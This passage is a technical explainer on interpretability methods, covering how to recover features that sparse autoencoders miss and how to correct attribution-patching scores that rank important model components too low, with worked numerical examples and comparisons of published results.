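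Suppose there are 200 held-out examples with the concept and 1,000 without it. The encoder activates the latent on 120 of the 200 and on 10 of the 1,000. After re-selection, the counts are 170 and 14, so recall rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.4%. The researcher should then lower the encoder's threshold for this latent until the latent also fires on 14 of the examples without the concept. If it then fires on 165 of the examples with the concept, the lower threshold achieves nearly the same result with no extra computation. If it fires on only 125, re-selection has separated the concept from interference better than a lower threshold could. The researcher should choose the number of latents, the penalty and the threshold on a separate set of examples, because otherwise the comparison will favour whichever method had more settings to tune.

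The $(1, 0.5)$ example shows that checking for lower reconstruction error cannot replace this test. The test should also cover a few concepts that the encoder already detected, because re-selection can turn off a correct latent while activating another.

The test takes little compute. On one GPU, Mendoza-Smith's encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second and OMP about 13,000. OMP would therefore take less than a second for 5,000 examples of one token each, but about 21 hours for a billion tokens, compared with 9 minutes for the encoder. It makes sense to re-select latents on a small labelled set first and process a whole corpus only if recall improves. Switching to the new selection rule also requires collecting new activating examples, because descriptions written for the encoder's activations may no longer fit.

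If the latent exists but stays inactive after re-selection, absorption is a likely cause, as with the S latent on "short", and the researcher has to retrain the SAE. If no matching latent exists, the researcher has to add a new direction to the dictionary.

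## Training a second dictionary on what the first left out

A second SAE trained on the residual can learn directions for features that the first dictionary lacks, if the residual contains those features. But the residual may also contain noise and the first encoder's errors, and the second SAE can fit these without finding any feature.

### What the residual contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the residual $e$ into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a part that is not:

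$$e = Bh + (e - Bh)$$

They fitted the matrix $B$ to predict the residual on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others.

A missing feature tends to end up in the linear part of the residual. Suppose the activation is $h = z_1g_1+z_2g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only $g_1$. The residual is then $z_2g_2$, which equals $(g_2g_2^\top)h$, a fixed matrix times the activation. If the dictionary contains both directions but the encoder estimates their strengths incorrectly, the error depends on which latents cross their thresholds, and a fixed matrix usually predicts it poorly.

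A matrix applied to the activation predicted about half of the residual, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A linear probe also predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length (the paper's summary gives over 90%). The matrix's predictions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so it was not just undoing shrinkage, which would have given a cosine near 1.

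Engels and colleagues expect the linearly predictable half of the residual to contain both features the SAE has not learned and dense components such as noise. If an activation contains noise that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the noise is part of both $h$ and $e$, so $B$ can predict some of it.

Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. The linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, widening the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear part. But the trend was clear only in the middle layers. In the others, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat.

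To find out whether the nonlinear part also contains features, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, in a case where the two were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part explained 41% of its variance, compared with 46% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, though the differences are small. Choosing latents again with the old dictionary hardly reduced the nonlinear part.

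Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

Later work challenged the comparison with random directions because moving an activation along them tends to affect the output little, probably because real activations hardly vary along many of them and the model is not very sensitive to them. One alternative was to move the activation towards another real one, but Lee (2024) points out that this direction depends on the original activation, which distorts the result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a more realistic random direction without that dependence, and the SAE errors no longer looked abnormally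 harmful. The residual does contain information that the model uses, but its effect on the output is not clear evidence of a special defect in SAEs.

### Fitting a second SAE to the errors

SAE Boost, a method from Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, adds directions for one kind of text. The researcher freezes a general SAE, runs it on text from the domain and records its residuals. A second, much smaller SAE then learns to predict each residual from the original activation:

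$$\hat e = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}h+b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = \|e-\hat e\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it outputs zero when none of its latents are active. After training, the researcher adds the two outputs, $\hat h + \hat e$, which is equivalent to using one SAE with both sets of latents.

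The training text matters as much as the training target. On general text, the leftover parts of common features can still contribute more to the average error than a rare feature does. In text from the rare feature's domain, the feature appears more often and so contributes more to the average.

Koriagin and colleagues trained second SAEs with 1,024 latents, about 5 of them active per input, on 1 billion tokens from each of three domains. They compared this with freezing the first SAE's latents and adding 1,024 new ones, and with fine-tuning the whole first SAE. The table shows the share of variance explained on layer 24 of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, and its last column shows the range on general text after adapting to each of the three domains.

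| | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE alone | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE on the residual | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.774 | 0.717–0.719 |
| New latents in the first SAE | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.708–0.716 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.448–0.517 |

The second SAE also improved the language model's predictions from reconstructed activations, reducing cross-entropy loss on Russian text from 4.72 to 2.06. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B were similar for chemistry and the UN debates but much smaller for Russian, where the first SAE had already explained 66% of the variance.

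Koriagin and colleagues say their method best balances performance on the domain and on general text. The table supports this, but the advantage over simply adding latents is small. Adding latents explained as much variance or slightly more in every domain, but it used 3 to 9 more active latents per input and did slightly worse on general text. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the domain text and the extra latents. Fine-tuning did much better in the domain without using more latents per input, which suggests that freezing the first SAE also preserves directions that suit the domain badly.

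The second SAE had little effect on general text because it almost never fired there, adding at most about one active latent per input. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, as latents that fire on the wrong inputs would. This interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens of training.

None of these figures measures the share of missed features that the second SAE recovered. Its latents had higher automated interpretability scores than the first SAE's (0.75 against 0.67 on one test), but one set was scored on chemistry text and the other on general web text. Koriagin and colleagues also report that the new directions had lower cosine similarities with the old ones than directions added by other methods did, which they take as a sign that the new latents capture more novel information. But subtracting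 the first SAE's reconstruction would lower these similarities anyway, because it removes whatever a new feature shares with the old directions.

Subtracting the first SAE's reconstruction can also distort the recovered feature. Suppose the first SAE's latents already explain 60% of a feature's squared length. The remainder is perpendicular to the part they explain, so its cosine with the full feature is $\sqrt{0.4}=0.63$. A second SAE that learned this remainder perfectly would still fail a cosine threshold of 0.8 for matching the feature. Researchers should therefore also check whether the new latent fires on held-out examples of the concept.

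### Repeated boosting and averaging over runs

A researcher can repeat the residual step and train a third SAE on what the first two leave over, and so on. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this sequential boosting with averaging the outputs of SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. If $g_j$ is the $j$-th of $J$ SAEs, boosting computes

$$r_1=h,\qquad r_{j+1}=r_j-g_j(r_j),\qquad \hat h=\sum_{j=1}^{J}g_j(r_j)$$

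while averaging computes $\hat h=\frac1J\sum_j g_j(h)$. Here each later SAE reads the residual itself, whereas SAE Boost's second stage reads the original activation. Boosting therefore has to run its stages in order, both in training and in use. Averaging can run them in parallel.

If only one of eight independently trained SAEs has a latent for a feature, averaging their outputs restores just one eighth of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. The latent is still in the combined dictionary, so someone searching for the feature could find it. In boosting, the missed feature remains in the error that each later SAE is trained to reconstruct, until one of them learns it.

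Gadgil and colleagues compared sets of eight SAEs with a single wide SAE that had the same total number of latents and about the same L0 as the boosted set. Stability in the table is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent from the other training runs, averaged over latents.

| | Gemma-2-2B: explained variance | Gemma-2-2B: stability | Pythia-160M: explained variance | Pythia-160M: stability |
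|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 0.948 | 0.27 | 0.987 | 0.20 |
| Average of eight SAEs | 0.974 | 0.63 | 0.929 | 0.73 |
| Eight boosted SAEs | 0.995 | 0.58 | 0.998 | 0.68 |

Boosting reconstructed best, and both combinations were much more stable than the wide SAE. But the averaged set's stability is weak evidence of coverage. Small SAEs mostly learn common features that other runs are likely to find too, so eight of them may contain many copies of the same latents. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged before different runs learn reproducible directions.

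The practical gains were modest. On four concept-detection tasks with Pythia-70M, the best single latent from either combination was about as accurate as the wide SAE's best latent, given the margins of error. With two latents per concept, boosting was more accurate than averaging on news topics (80.3% against 76.5%) and document language (96.3% against 94.3%).

Boosting also did better than the wide SAE at removing gender bias from a classifier of professions. But its scores were only 0.01 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 matches a classifier trained on balanced data. Averaging did worse than the wide SAE, and duplicates are a likely reason. The test deletes 20 gender-related latents, and if several of them are copies of the same latent, other gender-related latents remain.

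Later boosting stages tend to learn narrower latents. On Pythia-160M, an early latent responded to programming terms in general, while one from the last stage responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Gadgil and colleagues warn that such latents may be too specific to detect a broad concept on their own. A researcher who counts every late-stage latent as a newly recovered feature may therefore be counting pieces of features the first SAE already had.

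### Specialised dictionaries

If only one domain matters, there is less reason to preserve the general SAE. In an early version of this approach, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024, *Decoding Dark Matter*) fine-tuned a general SAE on text related to a small sample from the domain. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to select 13.9 million tokens from a general web corpus. Selecting documents by embedding similarity worked better than keyword search, especially when the test text had a different format.

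The fine-tuned SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. This is only indirect evidence of recall, because a latent that promotes a word may not fire every time the concept is present.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss treats rare examples. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, their tilted loss is

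$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\log\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one example with a rare feature has a loss of 10. An ordinary average gives that example 0.1% of the weight, while the tilted loss with $t=1$ gives it 89%. Tilting therefore counteracts the neglect of rare features, but it gives the same priority to any other example that the SAE reconstructs badly, including those dominated by noise or nonlinear error. Muhamed and colleagues report that tilting improved the detection of rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

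*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) instead trained new SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at comparable L0. A smaller share of their residual was also linearly predictable, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked. One latent responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to taste sensations.

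Almost all the training examples were multiple-choice exam questions in a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format instead of medical concepts. The nonlinear error also did not improve. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as smaller, but they report a higher value than Gemma Scope's when the error is measured as a share of the activation's total variance. They also suggest that training on one domain reduces absorption, but they did not measure this.

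### Why absorption defeats the residual method

Training on the residual cannot recover an absorbed feature, however much domain text is available. In the example with three directions, the latent for "short" points along $g_3$, which merges the general feature $g_1$ with the specific feature $g_2$, and it leaves no residual on that word. The second SAE's target there is zero, so its loss is lowest when none of its latents activate. If the first SAE has an L1 penalty, shrinkage leaves a small residual of $(\lambda/2)\,g_3$, so the second SAE would tend to learn the merged direction again. Boosting has the same limitation at every stage. Averaging over runs is also unlikely to help much, since absorption lowers the loss in every run.

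Hedging does leave something in the residual to recover. In the example where a single latent had to represent two features, its direction was roughly $(0.97, 0.23)$. On inputs with both features, the residual points along $(-0.23, 0.97)$, which has a cosine of 0.97 with the specific feature, so a second SAE could find that feature almost exactly. The general latent would still tilt toward the specific feature, because the method freezes the first SAE.

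### Adding a direction for a known concept

If the researcher can name a concept, labelled examples can supply the missing direction. The researcher collects activations with and without the concept, matched as closely as possible in other respects, then takes the difference between the two averages and scales it to length one to get the new direction $v$. A probe trained on the same examples determines when the new latent fires. The probe's weights may be a poor choice for $v$, since the best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the direction in which the network stores it.

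If the dictionary lacks the feature, the residual contains it, and the researcher can set the new latent's strength to $e\cdot v$ whenever the probe fires. This adds only what the first SAE left out. For an absorbed feature, $e\cdot v$ is close to zero, so the researcher has to first subtract the known feature from the activation, then encode the rest with the SAE.

On "short", subtracting $g_1$ leaves $g_2$, which the old dictionary represents badly. Its best approximation uses $g_3$ with a strength of 0.71, which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5. The other latents therefore need retraining on activations with the known feature subtracted. Moving the latent for "short" from $g_3$ to $g_2$ then reduces the error. A researcher who only wants to detect the concept can skip the subtraction and retraining and use the probe alongside the unchanged SAE.

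This approach adds directions only for concepts that somebody thought to label, so it cannot discover new ones. It also inherits any shortcut in the labelled data. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, for example, question marks initially distinguished the harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues similarly criticise probes in general because probes depend on curated data sets that isolate a behaviour, which limits their use for mechanisms nobody has anticipated. A labelled direction may also represent information that the model never uses.

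### Choosing a method

Before training a second dictionary, the researcher should trace the concept's probe direction on the missed inputs, as in the test for absorption. If much of the signal is in the residual, the second dictionary has something to learn. If existing latents supply nearly all of it, the residual method will not help, and the researcher needs a labelled direction or a different SAE design. The remaining choice depends mainly on whether the concepts are known in advance and whether the SAE still has to work on general text.

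| Situation | Method | Data and compute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown concepts in one domain, general SAE still needed | Second SAE on the residual | At least 200 million domain tokens, one small SAE | Keeps the first SAE's faults |
| Unknown concepts in one domain, general text unimportant | Fine-tuned or fresh SAE | Tens of millions of domain tokens | Likely to work poorly elsewhere |
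| Gaps across general text | Repeated boosting or a wider SAE | Large general corpus, several training runs or one large one | Increasingly narrow latents |
| One known concept, missing or absorbed | Labelled direction | Labelled examples, little compute for detection alone | No discovery |
| Absorption of many unknown concepts | Retraining with a design such as Matryoshka | A full training run | Risk of hedging |

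The token counts come from single studies, so they are starting points rather than requirements. With less than 200 million tokens of domain text, a second SAE may still be useful if the researcher switches it off outside the domain, where an undertrained SAE does harm. Saving the activations from the first attempt reduces the compute needed to compare methods, because fine-tuning, adding latents and fitting the residual can all use them without running the language model again.

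## Finding and correcting attribution scores that are too low

Attribution patching ranks a component too low when the component has a large effect but the gradient used to estimate that effect happens to be close to zero. Exact patching would reveal the error, but researchers usually patch only the components that already have high scores.

### Saturation

Suppose the output is a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and patching a component moves its input from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the true effect is −0.995. At 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.00247. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the input change of −12, which gives an estimated effect of −0.030, about 3% of the true effect.

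Adding the second-order term helps only a little. The second derivative at 6 is −0.00245, so the term is $\tfrac12 \times (-0.00245) \times 12^2 = -0.177$, which brings the estimate to −0.206. A better approach is to divide the change into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each one:

| Step | First-order part | Second-order part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3.6 | −0.006 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
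| 3.6 to 1.2 | −0.062 | −0.071 | −0.133 |
| 1.2 to −1.2 | −0.427 | −0.275 | −0.702 |
| −1.2 to −3.6 | −0.427 | +0.275 | −0.152 |
| −3.6 to −6 | −0.062 | +0.071 | +0.008 |
| Sum, before rounding | −0.984 | −0.007 | −0.991 |

Five steps almost recover the true effect, but two steps would give −1.56 because the second would start at 0, where the curve is steepest, and extend that slope over a distance of 6.

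Attribution patching can completely miss an effect that passes through a ReLU. If patching moves the ReLU's input from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2. But the slope and curvature are both zero at −1, so the first-order estimate is zero, and a single second-order step doesn't change it. Five steps of 0.6 give 1.8, because three of them start above zero, where the slope is 1. Running attribution patching in the other direction, from the contrasting prompt to the clean one, would also detect this effect, since the slope at 2 is not zero. Reversing the direction would not help with the sigmoid, which is flat at both ends. It also measures a slightly different effect, because the rest of the network is processing the other prompt.

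Saturation is a particular problem in a language model's attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is exactly a sigmoid of its score. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true ranks for the attention components of the language model Pythia-12B, and found that attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially keys and queries. Patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect if saturation were the cause.

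Their first fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. If patching query or key $n$ changes the head's weights from $w$ to $w'$, the new estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{fix}}(n) = (w'-w)\cdot\nabla_w M$$

In the sigmoid example, this uses the true change in weight, −0.995, instead of −0.030. Doing this separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other, so the new weights can be computed with one sigmoid per query and key. With this shortcut, correcting all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

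### Cancellation

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, which is ten times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' second fix, GradDrop, interrupts these routes one at a time. For each of the model's $L$ layers, it blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream and estimates every component's effect again. It then combines the absolute values:

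$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_{-\ell}(n)\big|$$

where $\hat\Delta_{-\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is $(10 + 0 + 1)/11 = 1$. This is no longer close to zero, though it equals the true effect only because of the numbers chosen.

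On one prompt pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst-ranked neurons. To check whether cancellation had caused their low ranks, the researchers divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above one means that other effects cancel most of the direct effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect routes can't explain its low rank, although two indirect routes might have cancelled each other.

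Kramár and colleagues call the two fixes together AtP\*. Recalculating the attention weights produced most of the improvement on the attention components of Pythia-12B. GradDrop also takes more compute because it needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

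### Bounding the effects of the remaining components

Neither fix guarantees that every important component gets a high score. To limit how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues set aside the highest-scoring components (1,024 in their examples) and patch random subsets of the others, many components at a time. A component's estimated effect is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that do not. If those averages are −0.42 and −0.30, the estimate is −0.12.

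The researchers then test the hypothesis that at least one of the remaining components has a true effect of size $\theta$ or more. The smallest $\theta$ for which they can reject this hypothesis at, say, 99% confidence is an upper bound on the missed effects. In one example, the ranking had missed a component with a large effect, and the bound reflected it fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompts, there was no large miss, and the bound kept falling as they ran more subsets. The test takes relatively little compute on a large set of prompts because each run can use a different prompt and still add to the same averages.

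The bound depends on the assumption that effects roughly add up. Suppose each subset includes every component with probability $p$, and patching components $i$ and $j$ together has an extra effect $s_{ij}$. The expected estimate for component $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i + p\sum_{j\ne i}s_{ij}$$

so strong interactions can bias the bound in either direction. A smaller $p$ reduces the bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets and the test needs more runs.

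### Correcting for curvature

AtP\* targets two specific failures. *When Attribution Patching Lies* instead starts from the whole error and divides it into a second-order term and a remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

The constant $L_3$ limits how quickly the curvature can change between the clean and the patched activation. A ReLU has no such limit at zero, because its slope jumps there, so the bound does not cover the ReLU example. The models tested in the paper use smoother activation functions. But if the researcher inserts an SAE into the model, the gradient may pass through a ReLU or a TopK selection. A later latent that is inactive on the clean prompt would then contribute neither slope nor curvature, however strongly the patch would activate it.

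Computing $\delta^\top H\delta$ does not require the full matrix $H$. Differentiating the product of the gradient and $\delta$ gives $H\delta$ with one more backward pass. When the change in activation is too large for one second-order step, the multi-step version uses $K$ of them, as in the sigmoid example:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M\!\left(a+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H\!\left(a+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\delta\right]$$

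This divides the bound on the remainder by $K^2$.

The paper's results for neurons suggest that the activation function causes most of the error. The paper instead attributes most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, not to a nonlinearity at the component itself. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when the researchers patched the input to a neuron's activation function and 6.2% when they patched its output. These are the same intervention, because setting the input to its value from the other prompt also sets the output to its value from that prompt. The extra error at the input therefore comes from the activation function. The second-order correction reduced the error at the input to 15.6%, still more than twice the uncorrected error at the output.

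The paper's argument relies on finding almost no correlation between the network's total curvature and the activation function's second derivative. But by the chain rule, the second derivative's contribution to the total is multiplied by the gradient between the neuron and the output, which the comparison leaves out. The simplest fix for neurons is to attribute effects to their outputs, as Kramár and colleagues did for this reason. Their fix for attention similarly takes the gradient after the softmax instead of before it.

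### What the correction gains

The main experiments use three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is Mary. In the greater-than task, the model gives the end year of a period, which must be later than the start year. The third task is factual completion. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. An important component with a score near zero raises this error sharply, which makes it useful for ranking misses.

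| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on IOI. The paper attributes this to changes in activation too large for a quadratic approximation. Five steps brought the error slightly below its original level. For GPT-2 on the greater-than task, five steps also improved the ranking, raising the share of the true top five heads that appeared in the estimated top five from 70.1% to 83.2%.

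After five steps, errors on factual completion still ranged from 32% to 64% across the models, and more steps may not remove them. The paper also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the clean to the patched activation and should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Gemma-2-2B's factual task, its error was 40.6%, almost the same as with five second-order steps. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Both methods seem to have converged to a value different from the measured effect. The measured intervention may have differed in some detail from the estimated one, in which case part of the remaining error does not come from the linear approximation.

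A bigger objection to the multi-step version is how much compute it takes. Five steps take ten backward passes for each component, while exact patching takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* timed both on Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons with four steps took about 132 seconds per layer, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

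The single-step correction can be much cheaper than exact patching if one calculation covers all components. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But when all components share one product $H\delta$, the correction for component $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac12\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component. Patching component $i$ alone involves only the term with $j=i$, and isolating that term takes a separate calculation for each component.

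### Flagging unreliable scores

*When Attribution Patching Lies* recommends a procedure called screen, flag and fix. The researcher first scores all components with attribution patching, then calculates a reliability score for each,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

and corrects only the components whose score exceeds a threshold. The reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate, so a high value means that the estimate is probably wrong.

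In the sigmoid example, $\tilde R$ is about 6, so any reasonable threshold would flag the component, although the true error is about 33 times the estimate. In the ReLU example, the estimate is zero and the score is undefined. The paper treats such cases as infinitely unreliable, which flags the component. However, the single-step correction is still zero.

The researchers tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, looking for relative errors above 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the procedure flagged 40% of the estimates, with 89% recall and 36% precision. This implies that out of 1,000 estimates, about 160 would have errors that large, and the procedure would flag 400, including about 144 of the 160. The score was much more accurate when the researchers left out the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation, or the quarter with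 the smallest true effects. That is encouraging, because missing a component with a tiny effect matters little.

The threshold does not transfer reliably between experiments. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components. Anyone using the procedure should check a few dozen flagged and unflagged components by exact patching before relying on a threshold.

Flagging also saves less compute than it appears to. The numerator of $\tilde R$ is twice the size of the single-step correction, so a researcher who has calculated the score already has the correction. The paper reports that correcting only the flagged components on GPT-2's IOI task kept 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute, but the 28% figure seems to leave out the compute used to calculate the scores. Flagging makes more sense as a way to choose components for exact patching.

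An attribution score that is too low can leave an attention head out of a circuit. In GPT-2, for example, earlier research had identified head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) as part of the IOI circuit. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. Correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have found L4H11 only after the correction, and one who kept the top 10 would still have missed it. Exact patching of the flagged head would have moved it to seventh.

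The correction barely changed how well the estimated ranking of all heads agreed with the true one. It mainly helped with heads close to the cut-off.

The errors were much smaller for SAE latents. The researchers tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 on the IOI task. The correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, so they probably ranked few latents too low on this task. That may not hold for larger models, or for latents whose effects depend on a saturated attention head.

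### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Patching a component exactly shows its true effect and the error in its estimate. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses those errors to adjust the estimates for unpatched components.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP ranks the components by the size of their estimates and divides the ranking into eight equal groups. It draws components at random from each group, patches them exactly and takes the median error of their estimates. It uses the rest of the patching budget on the components with the largest estimates, then adds the median error to the estimate of every component it hasn't patched. This works when most errors have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign in about half of the cases.

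The trade-off is that every random measurement leaves one fewer for the top of the ranking. With $N$ components, the total reduction in error compared with patching only the top-ranked ones is

$$N\,(\text{MAE}_{\text{top}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{guided}}) = G - E - C$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error, $G$ is what the best possible shift would gain, $E$ is what the method loses by estimating that shift from a sample, and $C$ is the error that the displaced measurements would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift achieved 96 to 97% of the best possible gain.

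Guided-AP, with 256 measurements per layer (64 of them random), had a lower mean error than a method that used the same running time for exact patches of the top-ranked neurons. On Gemma-2-9B's neurons, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Rescoring the Gemma estimates against a more precise calculation of the true effects lowered that model's reductions to between 10 and 23%.

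How the method estimates the shift makes a large difference. On IOI, using the mean error of the same 64 components instead of the median cut the gain from 17% to 5%, because a few very large errors distort the mean. Taking the median from the top-ranked components instead of a representative sample nearly doubled the error on IOI, because components with large estimates tend to have different errors from the rest.

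The method can lower the mean error without finding missed components, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate keeps their order from lowest to highest. Suppose two unmeasured components have estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 and true effects of 0.50 and 0.04. Adding 0.01 to both estimates reduces the mean error from 0.25 to 0.24, but the important component still ranks second. If the estimates have different signs, the shift can change a ranking by absolute size, but it doesn't help identify which components attribution patching has underestimated. In the Gemma experiments, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so recall could improve only slightly.

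The version for many prompts can correct each component separately. It measures some effects exactly on 50 calibration prompts, calculates each component's average error, and adds that error to the component's average estimate for any number of further prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using the exact measurements themselves as average effects was at least 5.8 times worse on every task, so a small sample estimated a component's error much better than its effect.

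The other tasks did not show the same benefit. On IOI, the correction increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52% and made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. On subject-verb agreement, neither model showed a statistically significant gain. The increase on IOI may be due to how the method chooses its measurements. On each calibration prompt, it measures the heads with the largest estimates first, so a head's measured errors come mainly from prompts where its estimate was high. Those errors may not represent the head's errors on other prompts.

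The same choice limits how well the method can correct ranking misses. On factual completion, the method took exact measurements of only 13 to 18% of heads and kept the original estimates for the rest. A head that attribution patching underestimates on every calibration prompt is unlikely to be measured and therefore corrected. The paper found no reliable improvement in how many of the ten largest average effects the method identified. When the method used learned errors to decide which components to patch on new prompts, one variant on Qwen3-8B reduced the mean error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects it identified fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. To recover missed heads, a researcher would have to choose some of the heads measured during calibration at random from all heads.

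### Methods that estimate something else

Several other methods also replace the simple gradient, but they do not all aim to estimate the effect of patching one component. Integrated gradients comes closest. When it moves a single component and holds everything else at its clean value, it estimates

$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

which is exactly $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at the five starting points gives −0.984, the first-order sum in the table, so most of the improvement over −0.030 comes from sampling the path and little from the second-order terms. The drawback is again cost, because every component needs several passes and exact patching needs only one.

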